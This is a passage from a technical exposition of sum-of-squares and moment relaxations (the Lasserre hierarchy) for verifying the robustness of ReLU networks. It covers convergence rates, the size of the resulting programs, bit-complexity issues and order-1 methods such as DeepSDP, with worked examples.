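Both variables are at most 2 there. Yet M(g) contains no polynomial of the form γ − x, so no certificate of any degree proves any upper bound on x.

The proof uses only leading terms, with monomials ordered first by the power of x and then by the power of y. A polynomial is admissible if its leading coefficient is negative when both exponents in the leading monomial are odd, and positive otherwise. The generators x − ½, y − ½ and 1 − xy are all admissible. Multiplying by a nonzero square adds even numbers to the leading exponents and preserves the sign of the leading coefficient, and adding two admissible polynomials cannot cancel their leading terms. So every nonzero polynomial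 in M(g) is admissible. But γ − x has leading term −x, with exponents 1 and 0 and a negative coefficient, so it is not admissible and therefore not in M(g).

Adding the redundant constraint 5 − x² − y² ≥ 0 satisfies the Archimedean condition without changing the region, so the condition is a property of the description and not of the set. Nie and Schweighofer list an equivalent condition, that every polynomial has some provable upper bound, and this fails in the example. ReLU networks with bounded inputs avoid this problem, as the layer-by-layer proof showed.

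### Bounds that become exact

In numerical experiments the bound often reaches the true maximum at a small order. *The Moment-SOS hierarchy* (Lasserre, 2018) explains this with a theorem of Nie. The bound becomes exact at some finite order if every maximiser satisfies three conditions from classical optimisation: the gradients of the constraints that hold with equality are linearly independent, each inequality among these constraints has a nonzero Lagrange multiplier, and a second-derivative test confirms a strict maximum in the directions tangent to these constraints. These conditions hold for almost all choices of the polynomials' coefficients.

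ReLU encodings are among the exceptions. At a point with v > 0, the constraint x − v ≥ 0 holds with equality, and the gradient of x − v is parallel to that of x(x − v), the polynomial in the equality constraint. The same is true of the constraint x ≥ 0 when v < 0, and at v = 0 the gradient of x(x − v) is zero. The first condition therefore fails at every feasible point. Exactness is still possible, as in the single-neuron example, but the theorem cannot guarantee it for a network.

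### Schmüdgen, Krivine and Stengle

Schmüdgen's theorem of 1991 needs only that K is bounded. In exchange, the certificate may also use products of the constraints, such as s₁₂g₁g₂. In the region above, one product is enough to prove the exact bound on x:

2 − x = 2(1 − xy) + 2(x − ½)(y − ½) + (y − ½).

The two descriptions of the interval are also related by a product, since 1 − v² = (1 − v)(1 + v). Schmüdgen's form includes this product, so the linear constraints would have been enough to prove the triangle's upper edge at order 1.

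The drawback is that m inequalities have 2ᵐ products, counting the empty product, and each needs its own sum of squares. The triangle network has 18 linear inequalities in its full encoding, so Putinar's form uses 19 sums of squares and Schmüdgen's uses up to 262,144. Keeping only products of degree at most 4 still leaves 4,048. A practical compromise is to keep Putinar's form and add a few chosen products to the list of generators.

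The theorem of Krivine and Stengle, which holds even when K is unbounded, states that p is strictly positive on K exactly when pa = 1 + b for some a and b in the set of Schmüdgen-type expressions. Parrilo's proof that Motzkin's polynomial is nonnegative similarly multiplies it by a positive polynomial first. Laurent points out that if p = γ − f, the unknown γ multiplies the unknown a, so finding the best γ is no longer a semidefinite program. One can instead test one fixed value of γ at a time, but this means solving many programs.

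Another certificate named after Krivine uses no squares. After scaling every gⱼ to lie between 0 and 1, it combines products of the gⱼ and 1 − gⱼ with nonnegative constants, so the search is a linear program. Chen and colleagues describe this approach as taking less computation but unable to reach the exact answer in finitely many steps on continuous problems. For example, −v² on the interval from −1 to 1 has its maximum of 0 at v = 0. Every product of powers of (1 + v)/2 and (1 − v)/2 is positive at that point, so any such combination equal to γ + v² must have γ > 0. Allowing squares proves the exact bound γ = 0, because v² is itself a square.

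All these theorems concern polynomials. *Axiomatic Positivstellensätze for Function Algebras over Ordered Fields* (Kim, Gehret and colleagues, 2026) proves a version for continuous functions, which would cover sigmoid networks without an enclosure. If p is positive wherever g₁, …, gₘ are nonnegative, then p = t₀² + t₁²g₁ + … + tₘ²gₘ with continuous, strictly positive t's, even without a boundedness condition. The paper gives explicit formulas for the t's, but verification remains difficult. With no constraints, one of its choices of functions reduces the formula to p = (√|p|)², which is true exactly when p ≥ 0, so checking the identity is as hard as checking the claim.

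### The dual: numbers that resemble averages

The argument with v = ±2R, which used averaging to rule out certificates, leads to the dual of the semidefinite program. The maximum of f over K equals the largest average of f over all probability distributions on K. Since f is a combination of monomials, its average depends only on the averages of those monomials, which are called moments. The moment relaxation of order ω searches directly for a list of numbers, one for each monomial of degree at most 2ω, that meets conditions every true list of moments satisfies.

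For a polynomial p, let L(p) be the result of replacing each monomial in p by its number. The conditions are:

- L(1) = 1;
- L(q²) ≥ 0 for every polynomial q of degree at most ω;
- L(q²gⱼ) ≥ 0 for every q such that q²gⱼ has degree at most 2ω;
- L(qhₖ) = 0 for every q such that qhₖ has degree at most 2ω.

The relaxation maximises L(f) subject to these conditions. Numbers that satisfy them need not be the moments of any distribution. Lasserre notes that theoretical computer scientists call such numbers pseudo-moments.

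Two kinds of matrix express the inequalities. The moment matrix has a row and a column for each monomial of degree at most ω, and each entry is the number for the product of its row and column monomials. If c is the coefficient vector of q, then L(q²) is cᵀ times this matrix times c, so L(q²) ≥ 0 for all q means that the matrix is positive semidefinite. The localising matrix of gⱼ is built the same way, with an extra factor gⱼ in every entry and a shorter list of monomials. For the single neuron at order 1, the moment matrix has the rows

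(1, L(v), L(x))
(L(v), L(v²), L(vx))
(L(x), L(vx), L(x²)),

and the ReLU equation requires L(x²) = L(vx). The localising matrix of 1 − v² is the single number 1 − L(v²). For the linear constraint 1 − v it is 1 − L(v), which involves only the average of v.

Applying L to both sides of a certificate gives γ − L(f) ≥ 0, so no list of pseudo-moments can give a value of L(f) above a certified bound. The values of the monomials at a true maximiser also form a valid list, for which L(f) = fₘₐₓ. The largest value of L(f) therefore lies between fₘₐₓ and γ^(ω).

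Pseudo-moments can also show that a certified bound is the best possible at its order. For the interval from −3 to 1, the values L(v) = −½, L(v²) = 4, L(x) = ¾ and L(vx) = L(x²) = 3/2 satisfy every order-1 condition and give L(x − v/4) = 7/8. Without the extra constraint, therefore, no order-1 certificate can prove an upper bound below 7/8 on x − v/4. No distribution on the neuron's graph has these averages, because x ≤ (v + 3)/4 on the graph, so an average of −½ for v would make the average of x at most 5/8.

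In verification, any valid certificate proves an upper bound on f, even if a better one exists. Pseudo-moments that fall short of the optimum prove no upper bound, but they can indicate where the maximum of f is.

### Reading off a worst-case input

When the maximiser is unique and the relaxation is exact, the ideal solution consists of the monomials' values at the maximiser. For example, maximising x for the neuron on the symmetric interval gives a moment matrix whose entries are all 1. This matrix has rank one, and its first row gives the maximiser, v = 1 and x = 1.

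With several maximisers the solution may mix them. Let the specification be x − v/2, which equals |v|/2 on the graph. Rearranging the one-neuron certificate shows that it is at most ½, and it reaches ½ at both v = −1 and v = 1. Giving the two points equal weight produces an optimal order-1 solution with the moment matrix

(1, 0, ½)
(0, 1, ½)
(½, ½, ½).

The point read from its first row is x = ½, v = 0, which is not on the graph of the ReLU. The matrix has rank two, and recovering the two points requires order 2.

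At order 2 the moment matrix has rows for 1, v, x, v², vx and x². At both maximisers v² = 1 and x, vx and x² all equal (1 + v)/2, so every column is a linear combination of the columns for 1 and v, and the rank is still two. The matrix is therefore a flat extension of the smaller one, which means it adds rows and columns without raising the rank.

A theorem of Curto and Fialkow turns this into a test. For constraints of degree at most 2 and a linear specification, suppose that the moment matrix of some order s ≤ ω, taken from an optimal solution, has the same rank r as the moment matrix of order s − 1. Then the pseudo-moments up to degree 2s are true averages over r points of K. Laurent shows that the bound is then exact and that all r points are maximisers. *Certifying Convergence of Lasserre's Hierarchy via Flat Truncation* (2011) shows that equal ranks at the highest order, s = ω, are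 sufficient but not necessary for exactness, and that checking lower orders as well generically detects it. *Lagrange multiplier expressions for matrix polynomial optimization and tight relaxations* (2025) describes this broader test, called flat truncation, as the usual one in practice.

Linear algebra then finds the points. Choose monomials whose columns form a basis, here 1 and v. Form the matrix A of numbers L(bb′) for b and b′ in this basis, and the matrices of numbers L(vbb′) and L(xbb′). Multiplying the last two by the inverse of A gives, in the example, matrices with the rows

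(0, 1), (1, 0) for v  and  (½, ½), (½, ½) for x.

Both matrices have the eigenvectors (1, 1) and (1, −1). The eigenvalues for (1, 1) are 1 and 1, which gives the point v = 1, x = 1. The eigenvalues for (1, −1) are −1 and 0, which gives v = −1, x = 0. Laurent traces this method to Henrion and Lasserre, who built it into their software GloptiPoly.

The test can fail even when the bound is exact. Most interior-point solvers return an optimal solution of the highest possible rank, which mixes all the maximisers, so the ranks can agree only if there are finitely many maximisers. The triangle network has infinitely many. Its output is twice the gap between the largest and smallest inputs, so it reaches its maximum of 2 at (0, 1, t) for every t between 0 and 1. In other problems no order gives an exact bound, so the ranks never agree. This happens in Laurent's example of minimising the homogeneous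 Motzkin polynomial plus a small multiple of x⁶ + y⁶ + z⁶ over the unit ball, even though the origin is the only minimiser.

A simpler test works for a linear specification. If the numbers L(zᵢ) form a point of K, the bound is exact and that point is a maximiser. Laurent also shows that when the maximiser is unique and the Archimedean condition holds, these numbers approach it as the order grows. For a network, it is enough to keep the input coordinates, move them into the allowed box if rounding errors have put them outside, and run the network there. If the specification value is positive, that input is a counterexample to robustness, whatever the ranks are. A low value may only mean that the solution is a mixture of maximisers. In the triangle network, the average of all the maximisers is (½, ½, ½), where the output is 0.

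## Choosing the degree: the size of the program against the quality of the bound

Raising the relaxation order ω never worsens the bound, but it enlarges the semidefinite program so quickly that order 2 is already impractical for a general network with a hundred variables. Convergence theorems help little in choosing ω, because the orders at which they guarantee an accurate bound are far beyond what any computer can handle. Practitioners start at order 1 and enlarge the program only if the bound is too weak.

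### Counting rows and moments

At order ω, the main matrix has one row for every monomial of degree at most ω in the n variables. In the moment relaxation this matrix is the moment matrix, and in the certificate it is the Gram matrix of s₀. We can count these monomials by writing each one as a sequence of ω stars and n bars. The number of stars before the first bar is the exponent of the first variable, the number between the first and second bars is the exponent of the second variable, and so on, with any stars after the last bar standing for unused degree. With two variables and ω = 2, ★|★| means z₁z₂. Each monomial corresponds to one choice of which ω of the n + ω positions hold stars, so the matrix has C(n + ω, ω) rows, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.

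At order ω, each entry of the moment matrix corresponds to a product of two monomials of degree at most ω in n variables, so the relaxation has C(n + 2ω, 2ω) distinct moments. The certificate has the same number of equations, one for each coefficient that must match. Each inequality of degree 1 or 2 adds a localising matrix, which is a single number at order 1 and has n + 1 rows at order 2.

| Variables n | Order ω | Rows of the main matrix | Moments | Memory for the linear system |
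|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 11 | 66 | 35 kB |
| 10 | 2 | 66 | 1,001 | 8 MB |
| 10 | 3 | 286 | 8,008 | 513 MB |
| 100 | 1 | 101 | 5,151 | 212 MB |
| 100 | 2 | 5,151 | 4,598,126 | 169 TB |
| 100 | 3 | 176,851 | 1.7 × 10⁹ | 2.3 × 10⁷ TB |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,001 | 501,501 | 2 TB |
| 1,000 | 2 | 501,501 | 4.2 × 10¹⁰ | 1.4 × 10¹⁰ TB |
| 1,000 | 3 | 167,668,501 | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ | 1.6 × 10¹⁹ TB |

The last column concerns interior-point methods, the standard solvers for semidefinite programs. They improve a solution over a few dozen steps, solving a square linear system at each one. *Tractable hierarchies of convex relaxations for polynomial optimization on the nonnegative orthant* (Mai, Magron and colleagues, 2022) states that one step with w unknowns and a matrix of q rows takes on the order of wq³ + w²q² + w³ operations. If every moment is an unknown, the system has w² entries of 8 bytes each.

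Solving the system takes about w³/3 operations. For n = 100 at order 2, this is 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per step, which would take more than five weeks on a machine that performs 10¹³ operations a second. Since w grows like n to the power 2ω, doubling the number of variables multiplies the time by about 64 at order 1 and by about 4,096 at order 2.

Order 1 has a formulation that needs less memory. All the entries on and above the diagonal of its moment matrix are different moments, so the solver can treat the matrix as the unknown, and the linear system needs only one equation per constraint. A network with 500 inputs and 500 undecided ReLUs has 500 quadratic box constraints, three constraints for each ReLU and the condition L(1) = 1. This makes 2,001 equations and a system of 32 MB instead of 2 TB. The same formulation does not help at order 2, because many entries of the matrix are the same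 moment. For example, z₁z₂ times z₃z₄ equals z₁z₃ times z₂z₄. For n = 100, it takes 8.7 million equations to force equal entries to agree, which is more than the number of moments.

The ReLU equations remove only a small share of the unknowns. Since x² = xv, any monomial that contains the square of a ReLU output can be rewritten without it. For one hidden layer with 50 inputs and 50 ReLUs, this reduces the number of rows at order 2 from 5,151 to 5,101 and the number of moments from 4,598,126 to 4,341,801. Splitting the matrix into smaller blocks can reduce the size of the program far more when the network has a suitable structure.

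Eliminating the affine variables leaves n equal to the number of inputs plus the number of undecided ReLUs. A 28 × 28 image alone contributes 784 inputs. Chen and colleagues, in their work on Lipschitz constants, say that available solvers cannot handle order 2 without such splitting, even when n is not very large. Mai and colleagues needed about 356 seconds with standard relaxations to bound dense problems with only 20 variables.

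### How fast the bounds converge

Let the error at order ω be γ^(ω) − fₘₐₓ. Putinar's theorem implies that the error tends to zero under the Archimedean condition, and Nie and Schweighofer gave the first general estimate of how fast. Baldi and Mourrain (2023) and Heijmans-Kuryatnikova, Vera and Zuluaga (2026) improved this estimate. Laurent and Slot (2023) and Baldi and Slot (2024) studied the cube, where the constraints 1 − zᵢ² ≥ 0 keep every variable between −1 and 1. The table gives these rates as collected in *Optimal degree bounds for sum-of-squares representations* (Taveira Blomenhofer, Gribling and colleagues, 2026). The constants depend on f and the constraints.

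| Result | What it assumes | The error is at most a constant times |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and Schweighofer | Archimedean condition | 1/(log ω)^α for some α > 0 |
| Baldi and Mourrain | Archimedean condition, n ≥ 2 | 1/ω^(2/(5nŁ)) |
| Heijmans-Kuryatnikova and colleagues | Archimedean condition | 1/ω^(1/(2Ł)) |
| Laurent and Slot | Cube, with products of constraints allowed | 1/ω² |
| Baldi and Slot | Cube, Putinar's form | 1/ω |

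The Łojasiewicz exponent Ł relates a point's violation of the constraints to its distance from K. A point near K that violates no constraint by more than δ lies within a constant times δ^(1/Ł) of K. The best possible value of Ł is 1.

For a ReLU neuron, the exponent Ł is 2. The point v = 0, x = t satisfies both inequalities and violates the equation x(x − v) = 0 by only t², but its distance from the graph is t/√2. The exponent is still 2 for a whole network with undecided neurons. If no violation exceeds δ, each neuron's output is within about √δ of the correct value for its pre-activation, and later layers enlarge these errors by at most a constant factor.

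With n = 100 and Ł = 2, the exponent in Baldi and Mourrain's bound is 1/500, so halving the guaranteed error would require multiplying the order by 2⁵⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰. The exponent in the bound of Heijmans-Kuryatnikova and colleagues does not depend on n, and halving the error requires an order 16 times as large. Under Nie and Schweighofer's bound with α = 1, halving the error requires squaring the order.

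In October 2026 Taveira Blomenhofer and colleagues proved that, under the Archimedean condition alone, the error is at most a constant times (log ω)⁴/ω², whatever the value of Ł, and that no better rate holds in general. They had extensive help from generative AI, and the results come with formal proofs in the proof checker Lean.

Their worst case has three variables and the constraints

z₁ ≥ 0,  z₂ ≥ 0,  z₁z₂z₃ + z₃⁵ ≥ 0,  1 − ‖z‖² ≥ 0.

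Given the first two constraints, the third is equivalent to z₃ ≥ 0, but the bounds on −z₃ converge to 0 at the slow rate above. If z₃ ≥ 0 replaced the third constraint, the bound would be exact at order 1, because the constraint itself would be the certificate.

Even this optimal rate gives no useful guarantee at orders small enough to compute. If the unknown constant were 1, the guaranteed error would fall below 0.01 only at order 340, where the main matrix for a problem with 10 variables has about 7 × 10¹⁸ rows. The theorem also applies only from some unspecified order onwards, so it gives no information about orders 1 and 2.

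Verification requires only the sign of fₘₐₓ. For this purpose, *Sharp Degree Bounds for Putinar Certificates in Terms of the Positivity Margin* (Zhao and Gan, 2026) states the result in terms of a margin δ > 0 by which fₘₐₓ is negative. For fixed constraints and any specification f of bounded degree, scaled so that |f| ≤ 1 on a certain box around K, if fₘₐₓ ≤ −δ, then f ≤ 0 has a certificate of degree at most a constant times δ^(−1/2) log²(2/δ). Reducing δ from 0.01 to 0.0001 multiplies this degree bound by about 35.

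The constant is the same for every such f, so for a given image it covers the comparisons with all nine wrong labels. A different image changes the constraints and may change the constant.

### Faster rates, and why ReLU networks miss them

In May 2026, *Squared polynomial approximation kernels for the hypercube* (Gribling, de Klerk and Vera) improved Baldi and Slot's rate for the cube to (log ω)³/ω². Taveira Blomenhofer and colleagues then proved that the optimal rate is 1/ω⁴.

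The polynomial f = −(1 − x²)(1 − y²) on the square shows that the error can be real at a small order. Its maximum is 0, since both factors are nonnegative there. The best bound at order 2 is 1/8, with the certificate

1/8 − f = ½(x² + y² − 3/2)² + ½x²(1 − x²) + ½y²(1 − y²).

To see that order 2 cannot do better, let L(x²), L(y²), L(x⁴) and L(y⁴) all equal ¾ and L(x²y²) equal 3/8, with L(1) = 1 and every other moment zero. These values satisfy all the order-2 conditions and give L(f) = 1/8. Raising the order reduces the error but never removes it, and the optimal 1/ω⁴ rate applies to this polynomial. Adding the product (1 − x²)(1 − y²) ≥ 0 to the constraints would make the bound exact immediately.

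The 1/ω⁴ rate holds for the cube and for any other set K that satisfies the Archimedean condition, provided that, at every point of K, the gradients of the constraints that hold with equality are linearly independent. In the usual ReLU encoding, these gradients are linearly dependent at every feasible point.

No other list of constraints in v and x can make the gradients independent at every point of the ReLU's graph. If the gradients are independent, a set K in the plane looks, near each of its points, like a smooth curve, the end of one, a region with a smooth edge or a corner, or an isolated point. The ReLU's graph has none of these shapes near v = 0, because it bends there.

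A smooth activation avoids the problem. The softplus replacement of Detailleur and colleagues satisfies x(x − v) = c with c > 0, so the inequalities x ≥ 0 and x ≥ v are always strict. The derivative of the equation with respect to x is x + (x − v), which is therefore positive. Gradients from different neurons are independent because each equation introduces a new output. A network of these neurons with a box of inputs therefore has the 1/ω⁴ rate, although the theorem does not show how the constant depends on c.

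### What "generic" finite convergence leaves out

None of these rates explains why the bound is often exact at a small order in practice. A partial explanation is that the three optimality conditions that guarantee exactness at some finite order hold generically, as Nie showed in *Optimality Conditions and Finite Convergence of Lasserre's Hierarchy* (2012).

Here, "generically" means that when the degrees of f and the constraints are fixed and all their coefficients can vary freely, the three conditions can fail only if at least one of a finite list of polynomials in these coefficients is zero. Nie constructed such a list. The exceptions have measure zero, so coefficients drawn at random from a continuous distribution avoid them with probability one.

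A general quadratic in v and x has six free coefficients, but the ReLU equation in a network encoding fixes them at 1 for x², −1 for vx and 0 for the other four. Training changes only the weights. Even random weights leave the encoding in the exceptional set, because the gradients are still dependent, and for some ReLU networks no finite order is exact.

Even when the three conditions hold, they give no upper limit on the order at which the bound becomes exact. *Complexity Aspects of Fundamental Questions in Polynomial Optimization* (2020) notes that the required order can be arbitrarily high. *On the hardness of deciding the finite convergence of Lasserre hierarchies* (2024) proves that deciding whether the hierarchy converges at a finite order is NP-hard.

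The bound is guaranteed to become exact at a finite order if the equality constraints alone have only finitely many real solutions. This covers networks in which every variable is binary, since an equation such as x² = x allows each variable only two values.

On the other hand, Nie cites a result of Scheiderer that whenever K has dimension 3 or more, there is some polynomial objective for which no relaxation order gives an exact bound. The feasible set of a network has the same dimension as its input set, so the result applies to any network with at least three freely varying inputs. That objective may be a complicated polynomial, however, while a robustness specification is linear in the last hidden layer, so robustness specifications may not have this problem.

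### Fixed order does not guarantee polynomial time

At a fixed order, the number of rows and moments grows only polynomially with n. Computing the bound may still take longer than polynomial time, because the numbers in the certificate may be too large to write down in polynomial time.

O'Donnell (2017), in *SOS Is Not Obviously Automatizable, Even Approximately*, gives an example with variables x₁, …, xₙ and y₁, …, yₙ and the equations

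xᵢ² = xᵢ,  2xᵢyᵢ = yᵢ,  yᵢ² = yᵢ₊₁ for i < n,  yₙ² = 0.

Every xᵢ is 0 or 1, so 2xᵢyᵢ = yᵢ forces yᵢ to be 0. The maximum of f = 2y₁ − x₁ − … − xₙ is therefore 0. An order-1 certificate for this bound uses the squares

(x₁ − 2y₁)² + (x₂ − 4y₂)² + (x₃ − 16y₃)² + …

After substituting the equations, the first square becomes x₁ − 2y₁ + 4y₂. The term 4y₂ is not in −f, so the next square, x₂ − 4y₂ + 16y₃, has to cancel it. This leaves 16y₃ for the square after that to cancel. Each coefficient is the square of the one before, and the last is 2 to the power 2ⁿ⁻¹. For n = 11 this is 2¹⁰²⁴, which is too large for a standard double-precision number.

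O'Donnell proved that every order-1 certificate for this problem needs numbers whose digit count grows exponentially with n, even if the user accepts a bound of 0.01 instead of 0 and adds the constraints xᵢ² ≤ 1 and yᵢ² ≤ 1. No algorithm can write down these numbers in polynomial time.

In this example a higher order helps. *On the Bit Complexity of Sum-of-Squares Proofs* (2017) points out that the system has a degree-4 certificate with small coefficients, and one is easy to construct. The identity

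y₁ = (2x₁ − 1)(2x₁y₁ − y₁) − 4y₁(x₁² − x₁)

expresses y₁ as a combination of two of the equations, with terms of degree 3. It removes y₁ from −f and leaves x₁ + … + xₙ, which equals x₁² + … + xₙ² by the equations xᵢ² = xᵢ. No coefficient in the resulting certificate exceeds 8.

Raising the order does not always avoid enormous coefficients. *On the Degree Automatability of Sum-of-Squares Proofs* (Bortolotti, Mastrolilli and Vargas, 2025) describes an example by Raghavendra and Weitz that has a degree-2 proof, but every proof of degree up to about √n needs similarly enormous coefficients. The paper also gives a condition that prevents this when each variable has finitely many possible values. Even for such problems, it is unknown whether a polynomial-time algorithm can always decide if an infeasibility proof of a given fixed degree exists.

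Gribling, Polak and Slot (2023) give other conditions, for continuous problems, in *A note on the computational complexity of the moment-SOS hierarchy*. They consider a set K described only by inequalities, one of which is R² − ‖z‖² ≥ 0. If R is not astronomically large and K contains a ball that is not astronomically small, one can approximate the bound at any fixed order in polynomial time. This result does not apply directly to a ReLU network, because the network's equations leave K with no interior. For example, the graph of a single ReLU is a bent line in the plane, which contains no disc.

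Their more general result allows equations. It requires a list of pseudo-moments L with two properties:

- L(q²g) = 0 only when q²g is a combination of the equations within the degree limit, where g is any of the inequality polynomials or the constant 1;
- no nonzero eigenvalue of the moment and localising matrices is astronomically small.

For one neuron at orders 1 and 2, averages over v drawn uniformly from [−1, 1] meet both requirements. For example, x(x − v)² averages to zero, but it is also x − v times x(x − v), the polynomial in the ReLU equation.

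Averages over actual inputs do not work for a pair of opposite ReLUs, x₁ = max(v, 0) and x₂ = max(−v, 0). The square (x₁ − x₂ − v)² is zero on all of K, but it is not a combination of the two ReLU equations, because both equations hold at x₁ = x₂ = 0 and v = 1, where the square equals 1. Merging the pair into one neuron, as in the smallest encoding of the triangle network, removes this obstacle and shrinks the program.

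### A working rule

A sensible verifier begins at order 1. If the bound on f is negative, the claim holds and the verifier can stop, even if the bound is far above fₘₐₓ. The solver can also stop before it finds the best bound, since any valid certificate with γ < 0 is a proof.

If the bound is not negative, the next step is to look for a counterexample by testing the input suggested by the pseudo-moments and running an adversarial attack. If neither finds one, a stronger relaxation may settle the claim.

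Adding redundant constraints is the way to strengthen the relaxation that takes the least extra computation. For the neuron with v between −3 and 1, the constraint x(1 − x) ≥ 0 made the order-1 bound exact without adding moments.

When redundant constraints are not enough, the verifier can raise the order for only some of the variables. In *A Sublevel Moment-SOS Hierarchy for Polynomial Optimization*, Chen, Lasserre and colleagues (2021) keep the order-1 relaxation and add order-2 matrices for subsets of the variables. The user chooses the number and size of the subsets. With 100 variables, 20 subsets of 10 variables add 20 matrices of 66 rows each. The number of moments rises from 5,151 to at most 23,851, compared with 4.6 million at full order 2, and storing the linear system takes at most 4.6 GB.

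For problems with nonnegative variables, Mai and colleagues replace each variable by its square, multiply the polynomial by a power of 1 + ‖z‖², and let the user set the maximum matrix size. Squaring the variables doubles the degree of the original polynomials, but the size limit keeps every matrix small. On the 20-variable problems, their method took about 5 seconds and gave better bounds than the standard relaxation.

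The full order-2 relaxation is a realistic last step only for small programs. With 30 variables, it has 46,376 moments and its linear system needs about 17 GB of memory, which rises to 800 GB with 50 variables.

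## What order 1 proves, and where it stops short

Order 1 is the smallest relaxation in the hierarchy and often the only one that fits in memory for a whole network. Its certificates multiply each linear or quadratic inequality by a nonnegative constant and each ReLU equation by a constant of either sign, and the remainder is a sum of squares of affine functions. These certificates are exact for many single neurons but become loose with as few as two neurons that share their inputs.

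### The 2018 relaxation and DeepSDP

Raghunathan and colleagues wrote the program from the moment side. Their matrix has a row for the constant 1, one for each input and one for each ReLU output. In the notation of pseudo-moments, they maximise L(f) over positive semidefinite matrices with L(1) = 1 that satisfy

L(x) ≥ 0,  L(x) ≥ L(v),  L(x²) = L(xv)

for every neuron, and L(u²) ≤ (l + h)L(u) − lh for every input u between l and h. In a deeper network, the outputs of each hidden layer are the inputs of the next, so they get the same kind of bound.

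Fazlyab and colleagues' method, DeepSDP, works from the certificate side. They write each constraint as a quadratic form with an adjustable multiplier, add these forms to one for the specification, and require the total to be negative semidefinite. For a box of inputs with multipliers τⱼ ≥ 0, the constraint form expands to 2Στⱼ(uⱼ − lⱼ)(hⱼ − uⱼ). For the claim f ≤ γ, the specification's form is 2(f − γ). If the total is negative semidefinite, its negative is a Gram matrix, and rearranging gives a certificate in M₁(g) + I₁(h).

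| Multiplier in DeepSDP | What it multiplies | Part of the certificate |
|---|---|---|
| One nonnegative number per input | (uⱼ − lⱼ)(hⱼ − uⱼ) | M₁(g) |
| Two nonnegative numbers per neuron | x and x − v | M₁(g) |
| One nonnegative number per pair of neurons | The slope constraint | M₁(g), redundant |
| One real number per neuron | x(x − v) | I₁(h) |
| The semidefinite matrix | Nothing | The sum of squares s₀ |

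Azuma, Kim and Yamashita (2025) analyse DeepSDP as the dual of a moment relaxation. DeepSDP and the 2018 relaxation therefore differ only in which redundant constraints they include. Fazlyab and colleagues report that DeepSDP gives tighter bounds, especially for deep networks, probably because of its slope constraints.

### Two neurons that share their inputs

Raghunathan and colleagues illustrate their relaxation on a network with two inputs between −1 and 1 and two neurons:

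x₁ = max(u₁ + u₂, 0),  x₂ = max(u₁ − u₂, 0).

The task is to maximise x₁ + x₂. If both neurons are active, the sum is 2u₁, which is at most 2. If only one is active, the sum is u₁ + u₂ or u₁ − u₂, again at most 2. The maximum is therefore 2, and the network reaches it at every input with u₁ = 1.

Each pre-activation ranges from −2 to 2, so the triangle relaxation gives x₁ ≤ (u₁ + u₂ + 2)/2 and x₂ ≤ (u₁ − u₂ + 2)/2. Adding these gives x₁ + x₂ ≤ u₁ + 2 ≤ 3. The point u = (1, 0), x = (1.5, 1.5) satisfies all the linear constraints, so 3 is the best bound this relaxation can give.

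Order 1 gives 1 + √2, or about 2.414, with the certificate

1 + √2 − x₁ − x₂ = (√2/4)(x₁ + x₂ − u₁ − √2)² + ½(1 − u₁)² + (√2/4)(x₁ − x₂ − u₂)²
 + ((2 + √2)/4)(1 − u₁²) + (√2/4)(1 − u₂²)
 − (√2/2)[x₁(x₁ − u₁ − u₂) + x₂(x₂ − u₁ + u₂)].

We can check it by collecting coefficients. The first and third squares each contribute √2/4 to x₁², and the ReLU term contributes −√2/2, so x₁² cancels, as does x₂² in the same way. The x₁x₂ terms cancel because the first square contributes +√2/2 and the third −√2/2. Each product of an input and an output cancels between a square and the ReLU term. For u₁², the contributions √2/4 and ½ cancel against (2 + √2)/4, and for u₂² the two contributions of √2/4 cancel. The first square gives the linear terms −x₁ − x₂ + u₁, and the second removes the u₁. The constants √2/2, ½, (2 + √2)/4 and √2/4 add up to 1 + √2.

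No order-1 certificate can do better, because the following pseudo-moments reach the same value. Take the averages over two points with equal weight, where u₁ = 1, u₂ = ±1 and

x₁ = (1 + √2 + u₂)/2,  x₂ = (1 + √2 − u₂)/2.

| Input (u₁, u₂) | False outputs (x₁, x₂) | True outputs | x₁(x₁ − u₁ − u₂) | x₂(x₂ − u₁ + u₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1.707, 0.707) | (2, 0) | −½ | ½ |
| (1, −1) | (0.707, 1.707) | (0, 2) | ½ | −½ |

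Neither point satisfies the ReLU equations, but order 1 imposes them only on average, and the errors cancel. The other conditions also hold because each output averages about 1.207 and each pre-activation averages 1. The sum x₁ + x₂ is 1 + √2 at each point.

The claim that x₁ + x₂ never exceeds 2.3 is therefore true but has no order-1 certificate. Adding the usual redundant constraints doesn't help. The slope constraint for this pair is (x₁ − x₂)(2u₂ − (x₁ − x₂)) ≥ 0, and its left side equals 1 at both false points. The bound 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 2 can be written as x₁(2 − x₁) ≥ 0, and its left side averages about 0.71.

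### The same solution as a picture

Every positive semidefinite matrix is a table of inner products, so we can read the moment matrix as a set of vectors, one for each row. Let **e** be the vector for the constant 1, which has length 1, and let **v** and **x** be the vectors for a neuron's pre-activation and output. Then L(x) is the inner product of **x** with **e**, which we can call the height of **x**, and L(x²) is its squared length.

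The equation L(x²) = L(xv) makes **x** perpendicular to **x** − **v**. By Thales' theorem, **x** lies on the sphere that has the segment from the origin to **v** as a diameter. The highest point of this sphere has height

½(height of **v** + length of **v**).

When **v** lies along **e**, this is exactly max(v, 0). When **v** leans away from **e**, its length exceeds its height and the relaxation allows too large an output. Raghunathan and colleagues conclude that constraints that keep the lengths small tighten the relaxation, so they write the input bounds as quadratics.

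In the false solution, the vector for u₁ is **e** and the vector for u₂ is a unit vector perpendicular to **e**. The two pre-activations are the sum and difference of these vectors. Each has height 1 and length √2, so each output can reach a height of (1 + √2)/2.

The picture also shows why order 1 improves on the triangle relaxation. For both outputs to reach 1.5 when both pre-activations have height 1, both pre-activation vectors would need length 2, so their squared lengths would total 8. But these vectors are the sum and difference of the two input vectors, so the total is twice the sum of the inputs' squared lengths, which is at most 4. One pre-activation vector can therefore have length 2, but not both. The triangle relaxation cannot use this constraint because it bounds each neuron separately.

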